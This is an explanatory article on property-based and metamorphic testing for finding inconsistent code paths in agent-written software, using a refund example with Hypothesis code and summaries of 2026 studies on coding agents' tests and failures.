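# Metamorphic and property-based testing for inconsistent code paths in agent-written software

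## One outcome, several code paths: the flaw and the tests that look for it

Property-based testing and metamorphic testing check software without needing the correct answer for every input. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that must hold for all valid inputs, and a library tests it on many generated inputs. In metamorphic testing, the programmer states how the results of two or more related runs must compare. Both methods are suited to finding a fault that ordinary tests can easily miss, where a program has several routes to the same result and one of them behaves differently. Like human programmers, AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code, can both introduce this fault and write tests that look for it.

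A constructed example shows how tests can pass despite the fault. A customer pays 50.00 for an order and later receives a partial refund of 20.00 for a damaged item. The customer can then cancel the order on the website, support staff can cancel it from their screen, or a nightly job can cancel it because the remaining goods never shipped. The first two routes refund the remaining 30.00. The nightly job refunds 50.00, so the shop pays back 70.00 on a 50.00 order.

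| Who cancels | Refund on cancelling, no earlier refund | Refund on cancelling, after an earlier 20.00 | Total paid back in the second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | 50.00 | 30.00 | 50.00 |
| Support staff | 50.00 | 30.00 | 50.00 |
| Nightly job | 50.00 | 50.00 | 70.00 |

Suppose the programmer (or the agent) wrote one test for each of the three routes. Each test creates an order of 50.00, cancels it and checks that the refund is 50.00. All three tests pass because none of the orders has an earlier refund, and without one, "return what is left" and "return what the customer paid" give the same amount.

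A *code path* is a route that execution takes through a program, such as the code behind one button, one web endpoint or one scheduled job. A *path-dependent flaw* is a fault in which two code paths meant to produce the same outcome produce different ones. "Path" here refers to the route through the program, not the order in which an agent received its instructions.

### Example tests, oracles and invariants

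The three tests above are *example tests*, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare each result with an expected value supplied by the test's author. David MacIver, who wrote the Python testing library Hypothesis, described their weakness in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019). His example is a test named for the general claim that a project accepts users up to its limit of collaborators. The test adds three users, all with addresses at the same email domain, to a project whose limit is three. If it fails, the general claim is false, but if it passes, a reader learns little about limits of one or fifty and cannot tell which details mattered. A test named "nightly job refunds a cancelled order" also has a name that is more general than what it checks.

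Adding one example test, for an order with an earlier refund, would have been enough to expose this flaw. But a programmer who forgot about earlier refunds when writing the job may well forget them again when writing its test. Generating orders at random avoids relying on the programmer's memory, but then nobody has worked out the correct refund for each order.

A test's *oracle* is the part that decides whether an observed result is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They use "observed" broadly, so a test can check the contents of a database as well as the value a function returns. This matters for refunds because the nightly job may report success while the payments table records 70.00 going out.

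A person can quickly work out the right refund for one order, but a test that checks thousands of generated orders, some with vouchers and shipping fees, would need its own refund calculation. Hughes (2020) warns against this approach in *How to Specify It!*, using the example of a function that reverses a list. To predict its output for an arbitrary list, the tester has to write the same function again, which takes as much work as the original and may well repeat its author's misconceptions. Similarly, someone who believes that cancelling an order means returning the whole payment will write that belief into both the job and the test, so the test will pass despite the mistake.

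A test can instead check something weaker than the exact answer. An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every reachable state of the program, whatever path led there. For the shop, one invariant is that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. Refunds totaling 70.00 on a payment of 50.00 break it, and a test can detect this without calculating that the right refund was 30.00.

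### Property-based tests

A *property* is a statement that must be true for every valid input or sequence of operations, and a *property-based test* checks a property on many automatically generated inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the exact form. Let f be the program, X the set of its possible inputs, pre the condition that makes an input valid, and P the property. The programmer would like to know whether

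> for all x in X, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x)).

X is usually too large to test in full, so the test draws a sample from it and checks P on each input drawn. In the refund example, x is a pair of numbers, the amount paid and the amount already refunded. The precondition is that the earlier refund is not negative and is smaller than the payment. The property is the invariant on total refunds. Without the precondition, the test could fail on an order that had more refunded than paid before anyone cancelled it, and the programmer would learn nothing about the nightly job from that failure.

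In Hypothesis the whole test takes a few lines, with amounts in cents:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(earlier=st.integers(0, 10_000), rest=st.integers(1, 10_000))
def test_job_never_refunds_too_much(earlier, rest):
    order = Order(paid=earlier + rest, refunded=earlier)
    nightly_job.cancel(order)
    assert order.refunded <= order.paid
```

The line that begins with `@given` holds the *generator* (a "strategy" in the Hypothesis documentation), which draws the inputs. This one draws an earlier refund and a remaining amount and adds them to get the payment, so every order it builds satisfies the precondition. The last line is the oracle. By default, Hypothesis runs the function on up to 100 drawn inputs. Nearly all of them include an earlier refund, so the faulty job fails almost at once.

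The first failing order might be one with 68.58 paid and 64.81 already refunded. Hypothesis then tries smaller values for as long as the test still fails, which is called *shrinking*. It should arrive at `earlier=1, rest=1`, an order of 0.02 with an earlier refund of 0.01, on which the job refunds a further 0.02. The test passes when the earlier refund is zero, so the reduced example suggests fairly directly that the job ignores earlier refunds.

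Shrinking is just as useful on real faults. MacIver describes a Hypothesis test of Argon2, a library that scrambles passwords for safe storage. The test varied the password and five settings. In the reported failure, every value was at its minimum except the length of the scrambled output, which was 513. At 512 the fault disappears. The underlying C code had a fixed-size buffer, and any longer output overran it. The library then rejected the correct password.

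Faulty code can pass a property test because the test's oracle may be partial. The refund test above would pass a nightly job that refunded nothing. Similarly, Naziri and colleagues point out that a test that checks only whether a sorting routine's output is in order will accept a routine that loses elements. The sample test in the Hypothesis documentation also compares the set of elements before and after sorting, but it would still accept a routine that dropped duplicates, since sets ignore repetition. In the refund test, replacing `<=` with `==` would catch the job that refunds nothing, but the stricter property is only right if the shop refunds cancelled orders in full. A non-refundable shipping fee would make it false. The right property depends on what the program is supposed to guarantee, so the programmer has to choose it.

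The method dates from *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), which presented a library of about 300 lines for the functional programming language Haskell. The user writes properties as ordinary functions, and QuickCheck tries each one on 100 random inputs, a number the paper calls "rather arbitrary". Claessen and Hughes left users to design generators for new types of data, arguing that a good generator requires knowing which inputs ought to be common. Andy Gill, an early user, found some failing inputs too large to understand and added shrinking, which proposes smaller ones. Using Wikipedia's list, Hughes counts more than 50 reimplementations in 36 languages by 2019. MacIver released Hypothesis for Python in early 2015. In April 2026 the developers of Hypothesis published a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories, which shows that the method has substantial everyday use.

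### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing began two years before QuickCheck with *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. When the program finds a new way to a point, it wrongly overwrites the stored distance instead of keeping the smaller of the two. In a small network, it returns 34 for the distance from c to a. Such an answer would be hard to check in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from a to c must be the same, and if b lies on the shortest route, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to the same total. Running the program on these further queries exposes the fault without requiring the true distance.

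The general idea is the *metamorphic relation*, a required relation between the results of two or more runs, usable when the correct result of a single run is unknown. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication between a relation on inputs and a relation on outputs:

> R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n at least 2.

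The tester starts from a source input and derives a follow-up input from it. The test fails if the inputs satisfy the first relation but the outputs don't satisfy the second.

In the refund example, the input relation is that two orders have the same payment, but the second has 5.00 more in earlier refunds. The output relation is that cancelling the second order must pay back 5.00 less. With 50.00 paid on each order and earlier refunds of 20.00 and 25.00, the customer's route pays back 30.00 and then 25.00, as required. The nightly job pays back 50.00 both times, which violates the output relation. The tester could have discovered this without knowing what either refund should have been.

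Chen and colleagues had a second motive besides the missing oracle. They argue that passing tests, which testers usually set aside, still contain information. One program in their report searches a sorted list, for example 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. So 18 must be at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but the program finds neither, because it skips an element whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. The search for 25 passed because 25 was not skipped. A tester can extend the nightly job's passing test in the same way, by keeping the order of 50.00, adding an earlier refund, and working out how the new result must differ from the old one.

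In the search example, the follow-up inputs depend on an output, since the tester needs the answer 6 to know which neighbours to look for. Cho and colleagues note that their definition does not strictly cover this case. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Chen co-wrote, uses a broader definition, in which a metamorphic relation may connect all the inputs and outputs in any way. The survey also stresses that a metamorphic relation is a *necessary* property of a correct program, so breaking it reveals a fault, but satisfying it does not prove that any single result is correct. For example, a nightly job that always paid back one cent too little would satisfy the refund relation, since the difference between its two results would still be right, and it would also satisfy the invariant on total refunds.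 The plain example test would catch the fault because it compares the job's result, 49.99, with the correct amount, 50.00.

### How the two methods fit together

The two methods developed separately but overlap a good deal. Hughes treats metamorphic properties as one of several kinds of property a tester can write, under the motto "Related calls return related results." Alzahrani, Spichkova and Harland (2022), in *Application of property-based testing tools for metamorphic testing*, likewise call metamorphic testing a very specific kind of property-based testing. When the methods are combined, the property-based library supplies and shrinks the source inputs, which a metamorphic relation does not generate itself. The relation supplies the oracle, because a generator cannot tell whether the program handled those inputs correctly.

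Adding one more run of the program turns the refund relation into a property-based test. In the code below, `job_refund` creates an order, lets the nightly job cancel it and returns the amount the job refunded.

```python
@given(earlier=st.integers(0, 10_000), rest=st.integers(2, 10_000))
def test_one_cent_more_before_is_one_cent_less_now(earlier, rest):
    paid = earlier + rest
    source = job_refund(paid, earlier)
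    follow_up = job_refund(paid, earlier + 1)
    assert follow_up == source - 1
```

The test follows all four steps that Zheng and colleagues list for metamorphic testing. Hypothesis generates the source input, the test derives the follow-up input by adding a cent, the program runs on both, and the assertion checks the relation. The remaining amount starts at two cents so that the follow-up order is also valid. That detail is easy to get wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues found that QuickCheck's standard generator and shrinker can miss cases or produce invalid ones when a test relates several inputs, and they wrote replacements for both.

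Both refund tests so far examine only the nightly job. A more direct check for a path-dependent flaw is to cancel two identical orders by different routes and compare the results, which tests a *path-equivalence relation*. A *stateful test* would also generate the preceding operations, including refunds. Whether comparing two routes counts as metamorphic testing depends partly on how the terms are defined. Naziri and colleagues would probably call it a "differential" oracle, which compares a result with that of an independent implementation, including another function or mode of the same program. But if the choice of route is treated as another input, the comparison meets the definition of a metamorphic relation, because two inputs that differ only in the route must lead to the same outcome.

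The QuickCheck paper already included comparisons of this sort. Claessen and Hughes had programmed two methods of deciding whether a set of logical statements contradicts itself, one much simpler than the other, and they wrote a property requiring the two to agree. The property revealed three bugs, caused by assumptions about the input that they had never written down. Both programs relied on no statement containing the same term twice, and the more complicated one also relied on no statement being empty. The nightly job has the same kind of fault. Its code is correct for every order without an earlier refund, but its author never recorded that it was meant only for those orders.

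## How often agents leave code paths inconsistent, and why their own tests still pass

Coding agents do leave real programs in a state similar to that of the fictional shop with the faulty nightly job, but it is hard to say how often. The 2026 studies that come closest to measuring this don't count path-dependent flaws separately. They count failures that overlap with or resemble such flaws, and a few describe single cases that fit the definition well.

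### Failures in software that keeps changing

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents leave code paths inconsistent. People tend to ask an agent for something, try the result and then ask for more, and the paper's benchmark, FeatureLoop, follows this pattern. In each of its 61 tasks, the agent develops one feature in an existing code repository over two to eight stages. One task asks for a menu that creates connected shapes in the drawing program Excalidraw, and a later stage asks for the connectors to reroute when a user drags a shape. After every stage, tests hidden from the agent check the new behaviour, all the behaviour from earlier stages and whatever the repository could already do.

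Twelve models attempted every task under three conditions. They completed 40.3% of the tasks when given the whole specification at the start, 51.6% when given one request at a time, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports and up to two chances per stage to correct the failures. Even with these reports, agents fully repaired only 113 of the 733 stages that failed at first (15.4%). Later changes also broke 73 of the 642 previously working requirements that a later stage checked again.

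The third condition left 263 failed runs. Feng and colleagues reviewed the record of each run and assigned it a primary cause, the earliest mistake that explained the outcome. In 39 runs (14.8%) the cause was inconsistent shared state, which means that parts of the program, such as a registry, a data store and a screen, had conflicting versions of the same facts. The nightly job would belong in this category if another component recorded partial refunds somewhere the job did not read.

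Most failures caused by inconsistent state came from the hardest tasks. None of the 12 models solved the nine hardest tasks, and inconsistent state caused 35 of those 108 failures (32.4%). On the 38 tasks that only some models solved, it caused 4 of 155 failures (2.6%). Keeping components consistent therefore seems to be a large part of what makes the hardest tasks hard. The 32.4% should be read with some caution because models that fail the same task often fail it for the same reason, so three tasks could account for all 35 cases. The researchers also had no successful runs to compare with on the nine unsolved tasks, and they labelled all the failures in a single pass.

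In another 57 runs (21.7%), the agent wrote the necessary logic but the real command, screen or web endpoint did not use it. In some failed runs of Hy4-Preview, a model from Tencent, the agent checked an internal merge routine with its own test, which passed. The live endpoint still had the old behaviour, so a user who had reported the problem would have seen no change. As in the refund example, two routes to the same outcome disagree, but here only the agent's own test uses the route that works. A test that sent the same input to the routine and the endpoint and compared the results would have exposed the disagreement without anyone having to work out the correct merge.

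The merge routine is an example of a habit that Feng and colleagues found in most failed runs, whatever their primary cause. In 198 of the 263 failed runs (75.3%), the agent either left out a relevant check of the route a user would take, or checked a helper or other stand-in instead. This explains how an agent can run many tests and still not notice that the user's problem remains. It doesn't show that the habit caused the failures, because the researchers reviewed only failed runs, and the agents in successful runs may have skipped the user's route nearly as often.

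### Faults between repositories and between requests

Inconsistencies can also arise when an agent has to change two pieces of code that interact. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 171 real tasks that require changes in at least two repositories. One involves oauth2-proxy, a program that handles logins, and Higress, which passes its cookies on. When oauth2-proxy refreshed a session, several cookies ended up in a single header and the login failed. Fixing this requires changing oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to send each one separately. The researchers ran each task's target tests on every combination of old and corrected repositories, and kept the task only if the tests passed with all the corrections in place and failed with any of them missing.

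GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of five models, solved 58.5% of the tasks. Incompatibility between the repositories was the most common cause of its failures, at 44.2%. The share was 41.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 40.7% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 29.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures include programs that would not compile because the two sides did not match, which a programmer would notice without any test. The typical fault is also a mismatch between two halves of a single route, whereas a path-dependent flaw involves two complete routes. CrossSWE is therefore good evidence that agents have trouble keeping distant pieces of code consistent, but only indirect evidence about routes that give different results.

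The other related measure is how an agent's additions affect existing behaviour. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each and gave them to ten agents. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent sees the code from earlier requests but has no memory of writing it. Hidden tests check each result, and the agent is never told whether they passed.

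On average, the agents complete 95% of requests given on their own, but only 51% of chains end with everything working. Much of the drop comes from compounding. At 95% per request, about 36% of chains would get through 20 requests without a failure, and 39% actually do. In the other successful chains, the agent broke something and later repaired it. Of the first failures in a chain, 44% broke something that had worked before. In 38.5% of first failures, every test of the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so anyone who tested just the new request would have accepted the work. When a first failure broke older behaviour, the agent had usually built that behaviour itself for an earlier request in the same chain.

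One of these failures, in the Python command-line library cleo, is a path-dependent flaw in almost the same sense as the refund example. At request 8, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels written above a function: `@app.command`, `@app.argument` and `@app.option`. Either of the last two, used alone, was enough to register the function as a command. Request 9 asked for a way to stack all three on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw in the history that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them so that only `@app.command` registered anything, tested the stacked form, saw all 41 application tests pass and reported the work complete. After that, a function with `@app.option` alone was no longer registered as a command, though one with `@app.command` still was.

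Cuadron and Gupta chose this case because it was easy to follow, so it is weak evidence of how often such inconsistencies occur, although only half of the 24 graded attempts at that request succeeded. They also counted a similar problem. A language model sorted 4,787 failed requests by cause and labelled 6.9% of them integration errors, in which the agent wrote code that the tested route never reached, for instance because it changed a sibling of the function named in the request. This is only a rough estimate, since two models labelling an earlier set of failures agreed on the cause only 55% of the time.

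### A passing suite of 1,553 tests

The same gap between tests and routes appears in a commercial product. In *All Green, Still Broken*, Bilal and Mughal (2026) describe a rental-search website that they built and maintain. The site uses language models to screen listings and draft messages, but they do not say that agents wrote its code, so the case is about test suites, not agents. In six weeks its test suite grew to 1,553 cases, all of which had to pass before a change could go live. Over the same period, the repository accumulated 252 bug-fix commits.

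The 252 fixes cannot be counted as bugs that 1,553 tests missed, because the suite was still growing quickly for the first three weeks and many of the fixes dealt with ordinary server code or with outside websites that had changed. A more useful finding is that 110 fixes, or 44%, concerned places that component tests cannot check. A component test replaces whatever it cannot control with a stand-in, such as a stored page instead of a live browser, or the settings of the first country the site served instead of the second. Bilal and Mughal used a crude method, sorting the fixes by keywords in the commit messages. They consider the 44% a lower bound because fixes with other wording fell into a general group.

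They also describe six defects that reached users while every test passed. One depended on the path a request took. Users could paste a listing's link into the search box, and the server handled the link correctly in all of its tests. But the search box sent its request through a script in the page, which needed a different kind of redirect than an ordinary request does, so the page never updated. In another case, users in the second country got an error when they tried to save a search, because a validator still applied a rule from the first country. That code also had a passing test, but no test had saved a search as a user from the second country.

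One defect went live twice. After the first fix, its only regression test ran without a browser, but the defect was visible only in a browser. Of the 252 fixes, 107 also changed a test file, but that count doesn't measure whether the new tests would fail if the defects came back.

Bilal and Mughal distinguish this problem from the oracle problem. A test at the wrong place never creates the condition that triggers the fault, so its oracle can't detect it. Property-based tests have the same limitation. A test that generates a thousand varied orders will still miss a fault in the endpoint if it passes them all to a helper. The most general remedy they adopted is a check that resembles a property more than an example. It displays every screen for the second country and fails if it finds the wrong currency, the wrong city or text in the first country's language.

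### Agents compared with people

None of these studies compares how often agents and human programmers leave code paths inconsistent, so they are not evidence that agents are worse at this than people. There are two partial comparisons, and neither finds a large difference.

Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request starting from either the developers' own code or agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests. Agents succeeded about one percentage point less often when starting from the agent-written code. The comparison excludes code with known faults by design, so it measures how easy sound agent-written code is to extend.

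The second comparison, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), covers tests in 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) from 391 Java repositories. For changes of equal size in the same repository, the odds that a pull request touched test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent had taken part. Agents added tests more often than people did, and modified or deleted existing ones less often. In the 95 repositories that the researchers could build, they found no difference in how much of the changed program code the tests executed. So the weaknesses of agents' tests may well be common weaknesses of example tests, which agents now write in large numbers.

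### What agents' own tests contain

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Of those that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. In merged pull requests, the projects' existing tests executed 61.5% of the added lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python.

In pull requests that included tests, the agents' tests raised coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. Coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In the other Java pull requests, the existing tests often already reached every changed line. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added new tests, but those tests ran other code.

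Error-handling code had the lowest test coverage. In Python, no test ran 81.0% of the lines added in error-handling blocks. In Java the figure was 86.0%, though it is based on only 43 lines. When the payment company rejects a cancellation, for example, the error-handling code must still leave the shop's records correct. If no test runs that code, the tests can't detect that it is inconsistent with the other code paths.

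A test can also run the right code and check very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed how six models worked on 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Across the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, the test files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, roughly five to one. The difference for the refund example would be this:

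```python
print(order.refunded)           # shows the amount
assert order.refunded == 5000   # fails if the amount is wrong
```

The first line prints an amount but has no oracle, so the agent has to decide whether the number is right. If the amount is wrong next month, the line will still print it without failing. Depending on the model, 51.5% to 59.7% of assertions required an exact value, while 3.5% to 9.2% allowed a range or an approximate value, or expected a particular error. These categories don't show how many tests compare two code paths, since an assertion that two results are equal would count as an exact check.

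The models differed greatly in how often they wrote tests, but this had little to do with how many bugs they fixed. Chen, Peng and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of the models, asking two to write new test files and two not to.

| Model | Tasks with new test files | Bugs fixed (of 500) | Changed instruction | Bugs fixed after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 372 | none | – |
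| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 371 | write tests | 366 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 359 | write tests | 359 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 317 | write no tests | 304 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 305 | none | – |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 300 | write no tests | 291 |

None of the four changes in bugs fixed is statistically significant. The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which under the new instruction wrote test files on 466 tasks where it had written none before, but fixed the same number of bugs. The tests may still have helped, because the results for Kimi and DeepSeek are compatible with a loss of about six percentage points, and agents that wrote no test files could still run a project's existing tests. The models are also a year old. Still, asking an agent for more tests of the kind it already writes does not appear to be an effective way to get more correct code.

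More recent agents test before nearly every submission, with similar results. In the chains of 20 requests, Cuadron and Gupta found that agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. When the last local run had passed, the submission failed its hidden tests 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so a pass lowered the risk by less than one percentage point. Of the missed requests, 59% followed a passing run. The agents had tested the behavior they implemented, which was not always the behavior requested.

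### Why one example per path cannot reveal the disagreement

In the refund example, all three tests passed because none of the orders had an earlier refund. The nightly job overpays by exactly the amount already refunded, so tests on orders without an earlier refund would pass whatever the price.

Now suppose that whoever tested the customer's route did think of earlier refunds. There is still one example per path, and one of the examples now includes the awkward history:

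| | No earlier refund | Earlier refund of 20.00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | no test | test expects 30.00 and passes |
| Support staff | test expects 50.00 and passes | no test |
| Nightly job | test expects 50.00 and passes | no test; the job pays 50.00 instead of 30.00 |

The three tests cover both an earlier refund and the faulty route, but no single test combines them. Comparing their results doesn't reveal the fault either. The customer's route refunded 30.00 and the nightly job refunded 50.00, and both amounts are correct because the orders were different. To find the fault, a test has to send an order with an earlier refund through the nightly job.

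Three routes and two histories make six combinations. If an order may also have a voucher or not, a shipping fee or not, and one item or several, there are 3 × 2⁴ = 48, and one example per route covers three of them. It's unreasonable to expect anyone to write all 48 tests by hand, and most of them would find no bugs.

Coverage figures don't reveal the gap. The nightly job's test executes every line of the job, so a report would show 100% coverage even though the job never subtracts the earlier refund. Coverage tools cannot mark a missing line as untested. High coverage is therefore not a sign that the routes agree, although low coverage of the kind that Dipongkor and colleagues measured is a sign that there could be undetected faults.

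Agents receive their work one request at a time, which makes this gap more likely. Suppose the shop had no partial refunds at first. When the agent wrote the nightly job, returning the whole payment was correct, and so was the job's test. Some requests later, the owner asks for partial refunds. The agent adds them, updates the customer's route and the support screen, and writes a test for each, but overlooks the job. The job's test still passes because it was written before partial refunds existed, and the order it creates has no earlier refund. Since the test passes, the agent has no reason to revisit it.

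There is some evidence that agents are weak at handling tests that still pass after a code change but no longer check the updated behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding tools could repair failing tests but did worst on these outdated passing tests, because the tools act in response to failures.

### What example tests do well

Example tests can still catch these mistakes, and the benchmarks above relied largely on them to do so. In the cleo case, as with the refund flaw, one well-chosen example was enough. The project's developers had written that test years before any agent saw the request. It decorates a function and checks that the application now has a command with that name. It caught what the agent's tests missed because its author knew that a lone decorator ought to work.

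They are also cheap and quick to run. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one round of their hidden tests costs about a tenth of a cent in computing, and half of the rounds finished within about 17 seconds. That excludes the cost of writing the tests, which is not always small for an agent. When Chen, Peng and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it read 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) but fixed 13 fewer bugs.

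A failing example is also easy to act on. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one round when told only that a submission had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. For two of the models, one round with the failing tests named repaired about as many mistakes as three rounds without them. A property-based test can help in much the same way if its shrunk input is small and readable, so these results support showing agents concrete failures more than they support writing tests by hand.

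The strongest reason to keep example tests is that much of a program's required behaviour is exact. In FeatureLoop, the most common cause of failure was a mismatch in behaviour or interface, which accounted for 70 of the 263 failed runs. The agent had worked on the right part of the program, but the output had the wrong order or format, an error message had the wrong text, or an update came at the wrong time. Comparing two code paths would reveal such a mistake only if the agent had made it in just one of them. If all three ways of cancelling an order sent the customer the same wrong message, comparing them would show no difference, and only a test that specified the correct message would catch the mistake.

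## Turning "the same outcome" into relations a test can check

A test that compares code paths can stand in for dozens of handwritten examples, but first someone has to decide what it means for two paths to have the same outcome. "The order is cancelled" is too vague to test. The programmer can make it precise in five steps:

1. Name the outcome in terms a customer would recognise. In the refund example, the shop will not ship the order, and the customer has back everything they paid for it.
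2. List every entry point that can produce this outcome: the website, the support screen and the nightly job.
3. Decide which parts of the stored data must be equal afterwards.
4. Write the relation between the routes.
5. Add an invariant, in case every route makes the same mistake.

The comparison covers only the routes on the list. Searching the code for every line that marks an order as cancelled or requests a refund from the payment company may reveal routes that nobody remembered, such as a script for importing old orders. The test should also enter each route at the same point as a user or the scheduler. Otherwise it can repeat the mistake from the FeatureLoop benchmark, where an agent tested an internal merge routine while the live endpoint still had the old behaviour.

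### The path-equivalence relation

Let s be a state of the program, and let a and b be two procedures that the specification expects to give the same outcome from s. Write run(a, s) for the state after a has run, and let o be a function that selects the part of the state that counts. The path-equivalence relation is

> o(run(a, s)) = o(run(b, s)).

The relation has to hold for every state s from which both procedures may run. If the nightly job only cancels orders more than 30 days old, a test that gives it an order from yesterday will report a meaningless difference. Both procedures also have to start from s. If a test cancelled an order on the website and then ran the nightly job on that same order, the job would start from an order that was already cancelled, so the test below builds an identical order for each route.

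```python
ROUTES = [website.cancel, support.cancel, nightly_job.cancel]

def observe(order):
    return order.status, order.refunded

@given(earlier=st.integers(0, 10_000), rest=st.integers(1, 10_000))
def test_every_route_cancels_alike(earlier, rest):
    seen = []
    for cancel in ROUTES:
        order = Order(paid=earlier + rest, refunded=earlier)
        cancel(order)
        seen.append(observe(order))
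    assert seen[0] == seen[1] == seen[2]   # path equivalence
    assert order.refunded <= order.paid    # invariant
```

`observe` implements o. For an order of 50.00 with an earlier refund of 20.00, it returns a total refund of 50.00 after each of the first two routes and 70.00 after the nightly job, so the first assertion fails. Hypothesis should shrink this to the same order as before, two cents with one cent already refunded, where the totals are 2, 2 and 3 cents.

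Checking three routes takes only two comparisons, because if the first result equals the second and the second equals the third, all three are equal. If one route's result differs from the other two, that route may still be the correct one. For example, the website and the support screen might share a faulty refund function, leaving only the nightly job correct.

### Choosing what to compare

What the test can find depends on o. Here are three choices for the order of 50.00 with an earlier refund of 20.00:

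| What o selects | After the customer's route | After the nightly job | Result of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status, total refunded, time of cancelling | cancelled, 50.00, 14:02:07.113 | cancelled, 70.00, 14:02:07.121 | fails on every order, even after someone repairs the job |
| Status | cancelled | cancelled | passes on every order |
| Status, total refunded | cancelled, 50.00 | cancelled, 70.00 | fails only on orders with an earlier refund |

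Including the time in o causes false alarms, because the two routes never run at exactly the same moment. Record numbers and a field for who cancelled the order also cause false alarms. The programmer can leave such fields out of o or, for the time, give both routes the same artificial clock. The clock is better if time affects the outcome, for example if the shop only gives refunds within 14 days.

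If the comparison leaves out refunds, the test passes and misses the flaw, because both orders end up with the status "cancelled" whatever happened to the money. This mistake is worse than including an unnecessary field, which causes a failure that someone has to look at. It is therefore safer to start by comparing everything the routes change, including the payment company's records and any emails to the customer, and to remove a field only when there is a reason for it to differ.

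Hughes chose what to compare in much this way. His example program is a binary search tree, which stores values under keys and keeps the keys in order. He expected that inserting two entries in either order would give the same tree, but the test failed even for two different keys. One tree had key 0 at the top and the other had key 1. Since the contents were the same, and only the contents matter to a user, Hughes compared sorted lists of the entries instead of the trees. MacIver makes a similar choice in an article in Increment, where one test writes a date as text, reads it back in and compares the two dates as text, because comparing date objects with time zones is complicated.

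Hughes also tests whether states that o treats as equal remain equal under o after the same further operation, which can reveal that o leaves out something important. Suppose o selects only the status, and a month-end audit marks orders as "overpaid" if their refunds exceed the payment. After cancelling, the customer's order and the nightly job's order have the same status, but the audit then marks only one of them as "overpaid", so o needs to include more than the status. Two random trees are almost never equal, so Hughes built equal pairs by inserting the same entries in two different sequences.

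### Mistakes that every route shares

Suppose an agent tidies the shop's code by moving the refund calculation into one shared function, and happens to use the nightly job's version. All three routes now pay back 50.00 after an earlier refund of 20.00. They agree on every order, so the path-equivalence relation holds. The last line of the test still fails, because 70.00 is more than the customer paid. (Checking one order is enough there, since the line above has already established that the three totals are equal.)

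The invariant is not enough without the relation either, because a nightly job that refunds nothing would satisfy the invariant. Comparing the routes would expose that job, but if every route refunded nothing, both checks would pass.

Hughes describes a way to close this gap, which he credits to Koen Claessen. It works like a proof by induction, with one property giving the result in the simplest case and another giving the change from each case to the next. For refunds, the first property is that cancelling an order with no earlier refund returns the whole payment. The second is the metamorphic relation from the first section, that each extra cent refunded earlier reduces the refund on cancellation by one cent. Together they determine the refund on every order of this kind. This holds only if the steps reach every case, which Hughes recommends testing too. Orders with vouchers, for example,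 would need a further property.

Hughes compared the kinds of property by running them against eight faulty versions of his search tree. A *postcondition* relates a single call's result to that call's inputs. A *model-based* property compares the program with a much simpler version, here a sorted list of entries. In the table, a kind of property detects a faulty version if at least one property of that kind fails on it.

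| Kind of property | An equivalent for refunds | Faulty trees detected | Average number of tests until a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant | Refunds never exceed the payment | 3 of 8 | – |
| Postcondition | After cancelling, nothing is left to refund | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | One more cent refunded earlier, one cent less now | 8 of 8 | 56 |
| Model-based | The total matches a simple ledger that the test keeps | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

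The averages exclude one fault that made the test inputs invalid. The number of tests needed varied widely, especially for the metamorphic properties, where the hardest case took 714 tests on average. A default run of 100 tests would find that fault only about one time in eight. Hughes needed 16 metamorphic properties to cover the tree's operations, compared with five model-based ones.

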